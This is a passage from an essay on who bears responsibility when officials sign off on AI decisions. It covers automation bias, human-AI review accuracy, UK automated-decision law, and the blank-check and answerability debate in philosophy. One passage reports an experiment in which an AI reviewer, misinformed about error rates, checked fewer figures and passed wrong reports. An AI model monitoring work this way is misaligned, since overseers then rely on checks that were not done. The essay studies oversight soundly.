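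AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that mock jurors were 22 percentage points more likely to think a radiologist had met the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once without the AI and then again with it, instead of only once with it. An agency could have its officials review claims in the same way, but only if it gave them time to read each claim twice.

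If people judge officials as they judge these doctors, a signatory who wants to protect herself has a reason to approve the system's recommendation. If it turns out to be wrong, she can at least say that the system agreed with her, whereas overruling a correct recommendation leaves a record of the advice she ignored.

### Judges who take an algorithm's advice

Public officials may get less protection from following a machine. About 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions and had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both in others. People blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9 percent of the scale. Going against the algorithm added about 6 percent. People also blamed the algorithm, but that didn't reduce the judge's blame.

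In a later sample of about 1,400, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. There was some evidence that people thought a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to use their own judgment, but it was not very robust.

Other experiments, on biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, found that advice from an AI did make the human seem less responsible, about as much as advice from another person would. The results therefore conflict on whether advice reduces blame for the person who takes it, but across these experiments, advice from an algorithm had roughly the same effect as advice from a human.

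The doctors may have fared better partly because the questions differed. "Could a reasonable doctor have done this?" is about fault, whereas "How much do you blame the judge?" leaves more room for anger about a death. People may also think that judging is the one task a judge should never delegate. If they think the same about deciding who gets benefits, an official who says she followed the system can't expect much sympathy, and neither can a minister who bought it, though none of these participants was judging a minister.

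### Workers who explain the machine's decisions

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who already work with AI systems. The six clinicians kept the final say over diagnosis and treatment. In finance, software made the final decision on loans, and the five workers had to explain the results to customers.

One banker said that customers who are turned down ask the banker why, not the system: "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." A loan officer had two customers who were friends in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and denied the other, and he could only say that he was sorry and didn't know why. Two branch managers described people who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed important context, but it gave them few ways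 to add any.

Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry. The workers were answerable for decisions they didn't control and often couldn't explain. The benefits official would be in the same position whenever a claimant phoned her. But the researchers didn't interview customers or employers, so they can't say how often workers who explain a denial are blamed for it. Each arrangement they describe also occurred mainly in one industry, so some of the differences between arrangements may be due to the industry, such as banking or medicine, rather than the AI's role.

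People with the power to overrule a system can still feel pressure to follow it. A recruiting director said his team could depart from the AI's recommendation, but that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". The mock jurors also treated rejecting standard advice as the decision a doctor had to defend.

*The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a longer field study with a similar finding. Employers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology expected workers to justify AI decisions they hadn't made.

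### From vignettes to real cases

Researchers usually tell the readers of a vignette what happened, but in a real case the two sides may argue for months about what the official could see on her screen. Tobia and colleagues note that most malpractice claims settle without reaching a jury, and that real jurors would hear experts argue for and against taking the AI's advice. AJMC (2026) also cautions that the experiment on reading scans twice can't predict real outcomes.

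Employers and parliaments differ even more from the participants in these online experiments, who have nothing to gain or lose from their answers. An employer knows the worker and may have chosen the AI system, so it has its own reasons for blaming one or the other. Members of a parliament may want to damage or protect a minister, and they can ask about contracts and staffing, which the vignettes leave out.

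The researcher also decides whom participants can blame. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to their story, participants saw the user as less of a cause. In real cases, someone first has to identify the developer as a person who could be blamed. After a wrongful refusal, for example, finding out who wrote the rule about back payments may take an investigation.

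## What a human reviewer can prevent

How much blame a signatory deserves depends on what she could have prevented, and many governments assume that she can prevent a lot. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which an agency can get around by having somebody rubber-stamp the results. Fourteen stress that people may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely. Green says policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms in these ways, and he thinks most of the evidence suggests that they can't.

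### What a proper review takes

A reviewer needs time, the right information, enough competence to use it, the authority to refuse, and some independence from the machine's opinion.

Time is the easiest of these to measure, and a court in Los Angeles shows what happens when reviewers have too little of it, even when no AI is involved. If someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check the request against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the staff spend four minutes on each case, with files averaging about 55 pages. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced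 the sum. The research assistants who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case, whereas the benefits official has less than one minute.

More time won't help the reviewer unless she can also see the payslips. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

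A reviewer's competence matters most when the system has misapplied a rule. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82 percent of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the definitions. A reviewer would also need to understand the definitions to notice that a system had mistaken a back payment for a wage.

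Reviewers need a practical way to override the system as well as the official authority to do so. When Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply a correction for each figure they rejected, those participants rejected fewer. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Some US agencies go further and require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which presumably discourages good objections as well as careless ones.

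A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. It was only 75 pence, though, so this is weak evidence against deterrence.

Reviewers find it hard to judge independently because they usually see the machine's answer before forming their own. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that compares medical information in claims for a sickness benefit, and a member of staff then reviews each case. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that the department acknowledged in its own risk assessment that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion. One remedy is to have reviewers write down a preliminary decision first. Green cites experiments in which this helped, but it doesn't save much time if officials have to decide every claim themselves before seeing the system's answer.

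### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to two kinds of error. The official might sign a refusal even though the payslips in front of her contradict it, or overlook a suspicious claim because the system raised no alert.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people read breast X-rays with a computer's suggestions. When the suggestion was correct, readers were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 20 percent of the time, and even very experienced readers were right only 46 percent of the time.

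Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. These revisions corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Time pressure didn't make the new mistakes more frequent, but it seems to have made them larger.

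People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Green describes both mistakes in real institutions. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, while American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant. People make both mistakes because they often can't tell which advice to follow.

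The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is so hard in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to supervise the machine. Green quotes her description of this as "an impossible task". Automation also deprives people of the practice they would need to take over, as it did with the junior pilots of Flight 447. In an office, the loss of skill may take years to show. An official who decided claims for ten years has probably seen enough back payments to recognise one, but a successor who has only ever signed off on the machine's decisions may not have.

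### Do reviewers make the decisions better?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experimental studies. On average, humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than the humans alone where the humans were stronger, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. This counts against sign-off, because agencies usually buy a system expecting it to outperform their staff.

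Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers, nearly all of them new. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks included creative work as well as decisions, so these averages can't be used to predict what would happen in a benefits office. But two largely separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction.

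Experiments on face matching come closer to sign-off. Participants judge whether two photographs show the same person, with advice from a system that is usually right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the average participant missed some of the system's rare errors and overturned some of its correct decisions, and so was less accurate than the system alone. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* also found that the average participant was less accurate than the system, but 46 percent did as well or better. An agency that tested its reviewers might find some who are useful.

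A reviewer who perfectly combined her own information with the system's would never make things worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves this in a mathematical model, then adds a realistic flaw called correlation neglect, in which people treat their own impression and the AI's advice as separate evidence even when both come from the same source. For instance, the official sees a high income in the record and a recommendation to refuse, and feels doubly sure, although the system relied on the same entry. When people have this flaw, a sufficiently able AI does better alone than a person does with its help. A related model, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), implies that an organisation should withhold a weak AI's advice, show people a middling AI's advice, and let a strong AI decide alone.

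The best evidence for review comes from the Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to check default judgments and gave them up to ten minutes per case. Some had an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Those students were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster than the rest. On six of the seven requirements they also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone, though these differences were not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but students without it did slightly better on those items.

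Court staff might do worse than the students, who had a checklist and more time. But the design has an obvious advantage, because checking a quoted payment date is much quicker than finding one in 55 pages. Many of the less encouraging results come from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight is generally disconnected from how people oversee systems at work.

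### Ten thousand claims

An invented calculation shows how a fairly good reviewer can still do harm. Suppose the official spots 60 percent of the system's errors and wrongly objects to 5 percent of its correct decisions. Suppose also that every objection reverses the decision, so that objecting to a correct decision makes it wrong. For 10,000 claims, the results depend heavily on how often the AI errs:

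| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions before review | Errors she spots | Correct decisions she objects to | Share of her objections that are right | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 57% | 850 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 475 | 39% | 675 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 11% | 535 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | about 500 | 1% | about 504 |

If the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, only 300 of her 775 objections are right, and her review leaves the agency with more wrong decisions than before. If the AI errs in 0.1 percent, about 6 of her 506 objections are right. Her skill is the same in every row, but when the AI errs less often, there are more correct decisions for her to object to. With these rates, her objections reduce the total number of errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 7.7 percent of cases.

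The better the AI is, the more reason an official has to sign everything, even if she is diligent. If she knows both her own record and the system's, and wants as many decisions as possible to be right, she should stop objecting, and her signature then prevents no errors.

Some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 10,000 decisions were refusals. When she wrongly overrides one, the agency pays someone who doesn't qualify, which is less harmful than leaving an eligible person unable to pay rent. At a 5 percent error rate, her objections do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and most people would probably agree that it is. At 0.1 percent, a wrongful refusal would have to be more than 80 times as bad.

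The rates assumed for this reviewer are not too pessimistic. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 participants caught an average of 54 percent of the errors researchers had planted. The unaided law students in Los Angeles also raised many false alarms. On the five requirements that at least one case failed, 12 to 46 percent of their objections were right.

If anything, 60 percent is too high for someone with less than a minute per claim. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time in minutes needed to find one. If κ is five minutes, Lijo's illustrative figure, a one-minute check finds 18 percent of errors, and finding 60 percent takes about 4.6 minutes. Checking 10,000 claims a month for that long would take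 more than 760 hours, the work of nearly five officials.

Lijo also calculates when checking stops being worth the time. If an error that slips through costs c minutes to deal with, and one found in time costs R minutes to repair, checking pays only when the error rate is above κ/(c − R). With c at 600 and R at 10, that is about 0.85 percent. But if a wrongful refusal costs the man the equivalent of 100 hours, the threshold falls below 0.1 percent, and even the best system in the table is just worth checking. An agency that counts only its own staff's time will stop too early. (The formula ignores wrong objections, which do most of the damage in the table.)

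The official can't know which row applies to her unless someone audits the system. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited decisions without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. A reviewer who underestimates the rate may miss more errors. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked reports by another AI, each containing nine figures. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per report and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of reports, instead of none. People may behave differently, but an agency that exaggerates its system's accuracy to its reviewers risks the same result.

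### Second looks and better tools

The official does so much damage in the table because each objection reverses a decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also counts flagging a case or passing it to someone else as intervention. Suppose each objection instead sends the claim to a specialist who spends half an hour with the original documents and always gets it right. At a 5 percent error rate, wrong decisions fall from 500 to 200, and the specialist spends about 1.3 hours for each error corrected. At 0.1 percent, wrong decisions fall from 10 to 4, and the specialist spends about 42 hours for each error corrected.

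Specialists also make mistakes. If they are right 95 percent of the time, the second look still helps when the AI's error rate is 5 percent, leaving about 240 wrong decisions. When the AI's error rate is 0.1 percent, the second look leaves about 29, nearly three times as many as the AI made by itself. At that rate, the specialists would have to be right almost 99 percent of the time to keep the total from rising.

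AI help can reduce false alarms. In Los Angeles, one requirement was that the evidence support the balance owed. The published figures imply that unaided students wrongly objected on this point in about 14 percent of sound cases, compared with about 5 percent for aided students. Suppose a similar tool let the benefits official spot 70 percent of errors and wrongly object to only 1 percent of correct decisions. At a 5 percent error rate, nearly four-fifths of her objections would be right, and even if every objection automatically reversed a decision, only 245 wrong decisions would remain, down from 500. At a 0.1 percent error rate, her objections would still do harm, raising the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 103.

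The tool would help much less if it too mistook back payments for wages. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* suggests training an AI to supply what the human lacks, which can make the pair more accurate even if the AI gets no better on its own.

It also helps to review cases the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using an AI to flag likely payment errors for human reviewers in the main US food-benefit programme. If the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases would raise that number to 25. However, the simulation assumes that four-fifths of the flags are real errors, a far better record than the official's in the table.

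The calculation leaves out an important benefit of review, which is that one objection can lead to the correction of many errors. If 100 of the month's 500 errors come from the rule about back payments, a single correct objection could lead the agency to fix the rule, which would correct all 100. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this systemic oversight from correcting single outputs. It requires someone who looks for patterns across many objections and can change the software, but it doesn't require a signature on every claim.

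### An excuse for a bad system

Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. It still let judges use the program in sentencing if they exercised discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green's objection is a good one, because there is no reason to use the program if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries remain if it is.

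He also argues that these policies move the blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Two officers were disciplined.

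The officers were at fault, since the match was plainly wrong and they could have investigated further. But as with Vasquez and Uber, their fault doesn't reduce anyone else's. A chief who knows that a tool is nearly always wrong can't reasonably rely on his detectives to catch every mistake.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and then get public approval. He reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he doesn't claim that review can never work. The Los Angeles assistant, which came later, might pass his test if court staff do as well with it as the students did. A review in which someone spends less than a minute with a summary would fail it.

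### The UK's legal test

Under section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define the phrase further, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal characteristics or behaviour. A minister can specify by regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

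The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, offered more detail in draft guidance in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that the human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the result;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
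- take the relevant data into account.

The human should do this for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026.

These criteria concern what the reviewer can do and what she considers, not how often she disagrees. That is sensible, because a good reviewer would rarely object to the decisions of a very accurate system. Green found that some earlier guidance treated constant agreement as a sign that a decision was really automated, which would push reviewers to reject correct decisions just to prove they were paying attention.

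The test also gives agencies a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. A person affected by a significant, solely automated decision is entitled to information about it and can contest it, make representations and have a human intervene. If the official's involvement counts as meaningful, these safeguards don't apply to the refused man, though he may have other rights of appeal. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that many employers described their recruitment software as merely supporting decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

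The benefits official would almost certainly fail the ICO's draft test, since she can't consider the relevant data on 10,000 claims in the time she has. The agency would then have to treat its refusals as solely automated, even though she signed every one, and give the man a way to have a human review his claim.

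## Whether a signature can make someone responsible

Signing a batch doesn't give the benefits official more time or a better screen, so her signature can't help her meet the control and knowledge conditions. But people can change what they owe one another just by saying something. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat has a duty to feed it, which she didn't have before she promised. If words can create a duty, perhaps a signature can make a person responsible for what a machine does.

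### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that a signature can make someone responsible. They agree with Sparrow that nobody can justly blame the programmers of a truly autonomous weapon and that punishing the weapon itself would be pointless. They propose that a president or a general accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, whether or not they behave normally. They call this a "blank check" because it settles who will be held responsible but not for how much. The commander would face blame and punishment for a particular killing even if this agreement were their only causal connection to it.

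Champagne and Tonkens compare making someone responsible by signature to the way the word "chair" stands for chairs. People made that connection by agreement, so nobody could discover it by examining chairs. Champagne and Tonkens admit that scapegoating also works by attaching blame to a chosen person, but they think informed consent can make the practice fair.

They give two reasons to think we already accept something similar. When patients or research volunteers give informed consent, they take on some of the responsibility for what follows. People also take on responsibility when they accept a role. A ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do, even if nobody can trace their actions back to her, as part of the post, and in exchange she gets its prestige. Accepting the blank check would likewise be a non-negotiable condition of high command, and the commander would get the praise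 if the weapons did something admirable.

Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse autonomous weapons, and they hope their scheme would discourage careless use of them. A general who expects to be punished for a massacre has a strong reason to test the weapons thoroughly or leave them in storage. If no officer will sign, the army should do without the weapons. They expect candidates to become scarce after a few disasters, which would make it hard for the army to keep replacing punished commanders. The possibility that officers will refuse is the most attractive part of the proposal, since a refusal by someone who knows the weapons well would be a useful warning.

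Neither reason shows that anyone can take on blame, though. A patient who consents to an operation gives up the right to complain about certain risks if the surgeon does the work properly. Her consent limits what she can demand for her own injury, but nobody thinks she is to blame for the complication. The blank check covers injuries to other people, who haven't agreed to anything.

The captain's post requires her to train and supervise her officers, and people can blame her for neglecting those duties. If an officer does something that no supervision could have prevented, it is not clear that the captain deserves blame, though the navy might still remove her from command and the victims' families might still expect her to face them. Champagne and Tonkens also mention the Nuremberg trials, but under the modern law of war crimes, a commander's responsibility generally depends on fault, meaning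 whether the commander knew or should have known what the troops were doing and failed to act.

### Why nobody can volunteer for blame

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, argues that the commander's declaration that she accepts blame is either ineffective or redundant. Suppose she tested the weapons properly and had good reason to use them, but one of them killed people who were surrendering. She is like a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. Announcing that she accepts blame doesn't make it fitting to blame her, just as announcing that he deserves hatred doesn't make it fitting to hate a man. If she instead sent the weapons out untested, she deserves blame for that whether or not she signed anything.

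The argument relies on the claim that blame requires fault, and Kiener checks this against several theories of blame. Some philosophers think blame is a negative moral judgment, others think it is an emotion such as resentment, and T. M. Scanlon thinks it is a change in a relationship, as when you stop counting someone as a friend. Kiener argues that on all of these views, blame has to respond to some fault, or we couldn't tell it apart from sadness or disappointment. Criminal punishment raises the same problem because, as Duff says, a conviction condemns the offender for a wrong.

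Champagne and Tonkens might reply that the law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, so the commander could volunteer for strict liability. Kiener thinks strict liability is a poor fit for war crimes. Legislators normally reserve it for minor offences that carry little stigma, and they usually impose it on whoever gains most from a dangerous activity. A massacre is a serious crime, and the commander uses the weapons to serve her country and protect its soldiers, not mainly for her own benefit.

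The person who agrees to take responsibility for the weapons consents only once, when she accepts the post, and she can't foresee then what the weapons will do. Her consent doesn't make strict liability fairer, because she has no more choice than anyone else who enters a strictly regulated trade. Champagne and Tonkens could instead let her decide from case to case. That would give her a real choice, but the discretion needed to make the scheme fair would also let her decline whenever a case looked bad, which would leave the responsibility gap open.

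Kiener's argument about blame is convincing, but his case against volunteering for strict liability depends more on the penalty. It would be deeply unjust to imprison a careful general for a massacre she couldn't have prevented. Docking her pension would be less unjust if she had agreed to that risk and the army had paid her well for it.

### Volunteering to answer

Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they are, either before or after it occurs. Someone who does so takes on an obligation to explain the harm to the people who suffered it, and perhaps also to apologise, check how those people are doing and try to prevent a repeat.

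Kiener's main argument draws on the philosopher David Owens's account of promises. Owens holds that promises bind us because people have an interest in authority over what others must do. If you promise to help me on Saturday, I can insist on it or let you off. Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have a similar interest in being owed an explanation. If they only get one as a favour, their injury looks like an insurance matter. If somebody owes them one, they can also release that person from giving it, so they have a say in what happens next. Other people have an interest in being able to help them by taking on this obligation.

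Kiener adds a second argument for readers who reject Owens's approach. On Scanlon's theory, the correct moral principles are those that no one could reasonably reject, and Kiener sees no reasonable ground for rejecting a principle that lets people volunteer to answer.

Only someone involved in developing or using the AI system can take on answerability for the harm it caused, because victims might see a stranger's offer as an insult or as an attempt to distract them from the people who should be answering. The offer is worth more from someone whose contribution was important or close to the harm. Taking on answerability is normally voluntary, so perhaps nobody will do it. Kiener thinks it can be morally obligatory when the harm is severe and no one else could meaningfully step forward. An employer could also make it a condition of a job, which he considers fair because having to answer is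 a much lighter burden than being punished.

Kiener also considers the objection that his proposal is redundant. If someone badly needs an explanation, anyone who can easily give one may already have a duty to do so. Kiener replies that wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't create one. Otherwise, his neighbour could oblige him to paint a house just by wanting it enough. Even where people already have a duty, a declaration can make it more definite, and where many people could answer, it shows the victim whom to ask.

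The objection is stronger if Kiener is right about strict answerability, which he later defended in *AI and Responsibility*. Many people would then already owe the victim an answer, so declarations would have much less of a responsibility gap to fill. Their remaining use would be mostly practical, because they give the victim the name of someone to ask. That could be the most valuable thing a signature does for a man who has phoned an agency six times and reached a different person each time.

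### What the official's signature adds

On Kiener's account, the official can take on answerability for the refusals she signs because she is plainly involved in them. She then owes the refused man a reply, and he can hold her to it. This is a new duty if she previously owed him nothing in particular. Taking on answerability doesn't make her deserve any of the blame for the system's mistake about his back payment. To give him a real explanation, she also needs access to someone who knows how the system works.

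An official's consent to answer for an AI's decisions may not be free if her job depends on it. Champagne and Tonkens hold that a person whom others force to accept the blank check is not liable, and that whoever forced her arguably is. An applicant who learns about the signing duty at her interview, has other offers and gets extra pay for it agrees freely in the ordinary sense. Consent is less clearly free when the agency adds the duty to a job an official has held for ten years and tells her to start signing on Monday or leave. If that threat makes her consent void, the manager who made it is arguably liable on their account. The bargain they describe also depends on the prestige of high office, and officials who process benefit claims don't get much of that.

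Even freely given consent may cover less than an employer wants. A benefits officer couldn't have known on her first day that the system would misread back payments, so she hardly agreed to take the blame for it. Requiring her to agree to answer claimants' questions is much easier to defend, because people who work in a benefits office expect to do that anyway.

The wording of the form partly determines whether she does wrong by signing something she knows she can't assess. If it reads, "I have examined this claim and the evidence for it," and she signs without opening the file, she has made a false statement, which is a fault even if the refusal was correct. Her signature could also deprive the man of the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions, by making it look as though he had already had a proper review.

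Suppose the form reads, "Issued by the agency's automated system under my authority." That is true, but she might still be reckless, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. She knows that some of the decisions are probably wrong. If the system makes fewer mistakes than clerks would, and withholding her signature would delay thousands of correct payments, the risk may well be justified. It is not justified if she has discovered that the system misreads back payments and signs the next batch without telling anyone.

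The agency bears much of the blame for a false statement that it drafted and pressed her to sign. She bears some too, because she could at least have told her manager in writing that she couldn't examine the claims. How much she is also to blame for the man's lost rent depends on whether an honest statement would have led anyone to look at his file.

A case in the United States is a clearer example of reckless signing. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC alleged that a chief executive signed a company filing, and a certificate vouching for it, without reading either. The accounts were wildly inaccurate, and the auditors' reports were forged. If the allegation was true, he didn't have the official's excuse, because he had only two documents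 to read rather than 10,000 claims.

### Executives who certify accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, required that certificate. The head of a large company can't check every invoice, so the Act is a test of what lawmakers can reasonably ask of someone who signs for more than she can read.

Under the U.S. Code (2010), a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge," it contains no untrue statement of an important fact and fairly presents the company's finances. That qualifier lets them rely on their accountants for what they don't know themselves.

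With those words alone, executives would benefit from knowing as little as possible. So the officers must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they designed the controls to bring them important information, and that they evaluated the controls within 90 days before the report. They must tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers or others with a significant role in them. This makes it harder for an executive who signs to plead ignorance, because she has certified that she kept herself informed.

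Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If she does so willfully, the limits are 20 years and $5 million. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough for a conviction, although a 2003 article, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued that reckless certification should also be a crime.

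Convictions for false certification have been hard to get. In an early case, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, as the New York Sun reported in *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*.

The SEC can also bring civil cases, but it seldom does so over certification. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, found that enforcement against executives of large listed companies in the S&P 500 is "nearly nonexistent". In their summary of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), they count fewer than two dozen cases against chief executives and finance chiefs under the certification rule from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year. In more than 20 years, it has never brought a case solely for negligent certification, and it has apparently brought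 only one solely for a knowing violation. It usually adds certification to a fraud charge, which requires proof of wrongful conduct anyway. The signature makes little difference in those cases, which is roughly what we would expect from Kiener's argument about blame.

Another rule in the Act applies even if the signatory did nothing wrong. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonus they received, and any profit they made from selling its shares, in the 12 months after it first published the faulty figures. According to Mondaq (2009), the SEC took seven years to use this rule against a chief executive whom it didn't accuse of any violation.

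Kiener's objections largely don't apply to this strict liability, because it takes back money that the executive gained while the accounts were wrong and doesn't brand him a criminal. But it works because executives get bonuses and shares, whereas the benefits official gains nothing from a wrongful refusal, so there is no money to take back.

### Reasonable steps in British banks

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. It assigns each senior manager a part of the business instead of having her certify individual decisions. She must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches there (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI*, 2026). These are the steps one could reasonably expect of a person in her position. She may delegate work if she chooses suitable people and supervises them properly. If a breach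 occurs, the regulator must prove that she fell short before it can fine her or ban her from the industry.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that enforce the regime, has seldom punished anyone under it. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reported 34 investigations and one successful action in that time. The number of investigations has grown since, but Linklaters, a law firm, calculates that those open at any time concern about one in 5,000 senior management posts, and suggests that the regime may threaten firms more than individuals.

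The recent cases in Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* concern managers who failed to disclose things they knew. Fuenmayor was the only person at his firm with full knowledge of certain foreign regulatory matters. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a substantial fine on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for recklessly approving a letter to the FCA that misdescribed his relationship with the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Neither man needed a technical audit to learn the truth, so these cases show that regulators will punish a lack of candour but reveal little about what a manager must do to understand a system she can't inspect.

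Managers increasingly face that problem with AI. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a parliamentary committee heard that managers find it hard to assess the risks of AI models and therefore to show that they control them. The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026. In July the FCA published a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent to the review wanted a different model of accountability. But CMS's *The Mills Review* calls the application of the "reasonable steps" duty an open question.

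In October the FCA followed the review with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a lawyer, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings shed little light on what it expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. That settles who must take reasonable steps, but a manager still has to guess whether testing an agent on 1,000 old cases is enough.

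### The person who releases the medicine

In the European Union, a company can't put a batch of medicine on the market until a Qualified Person has certified it. Directive 2001/83/EC requires this person to have a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject, and practical experience. She certifies in a register that the company made and checked each batch according to the law and the medicine's official authorisation.

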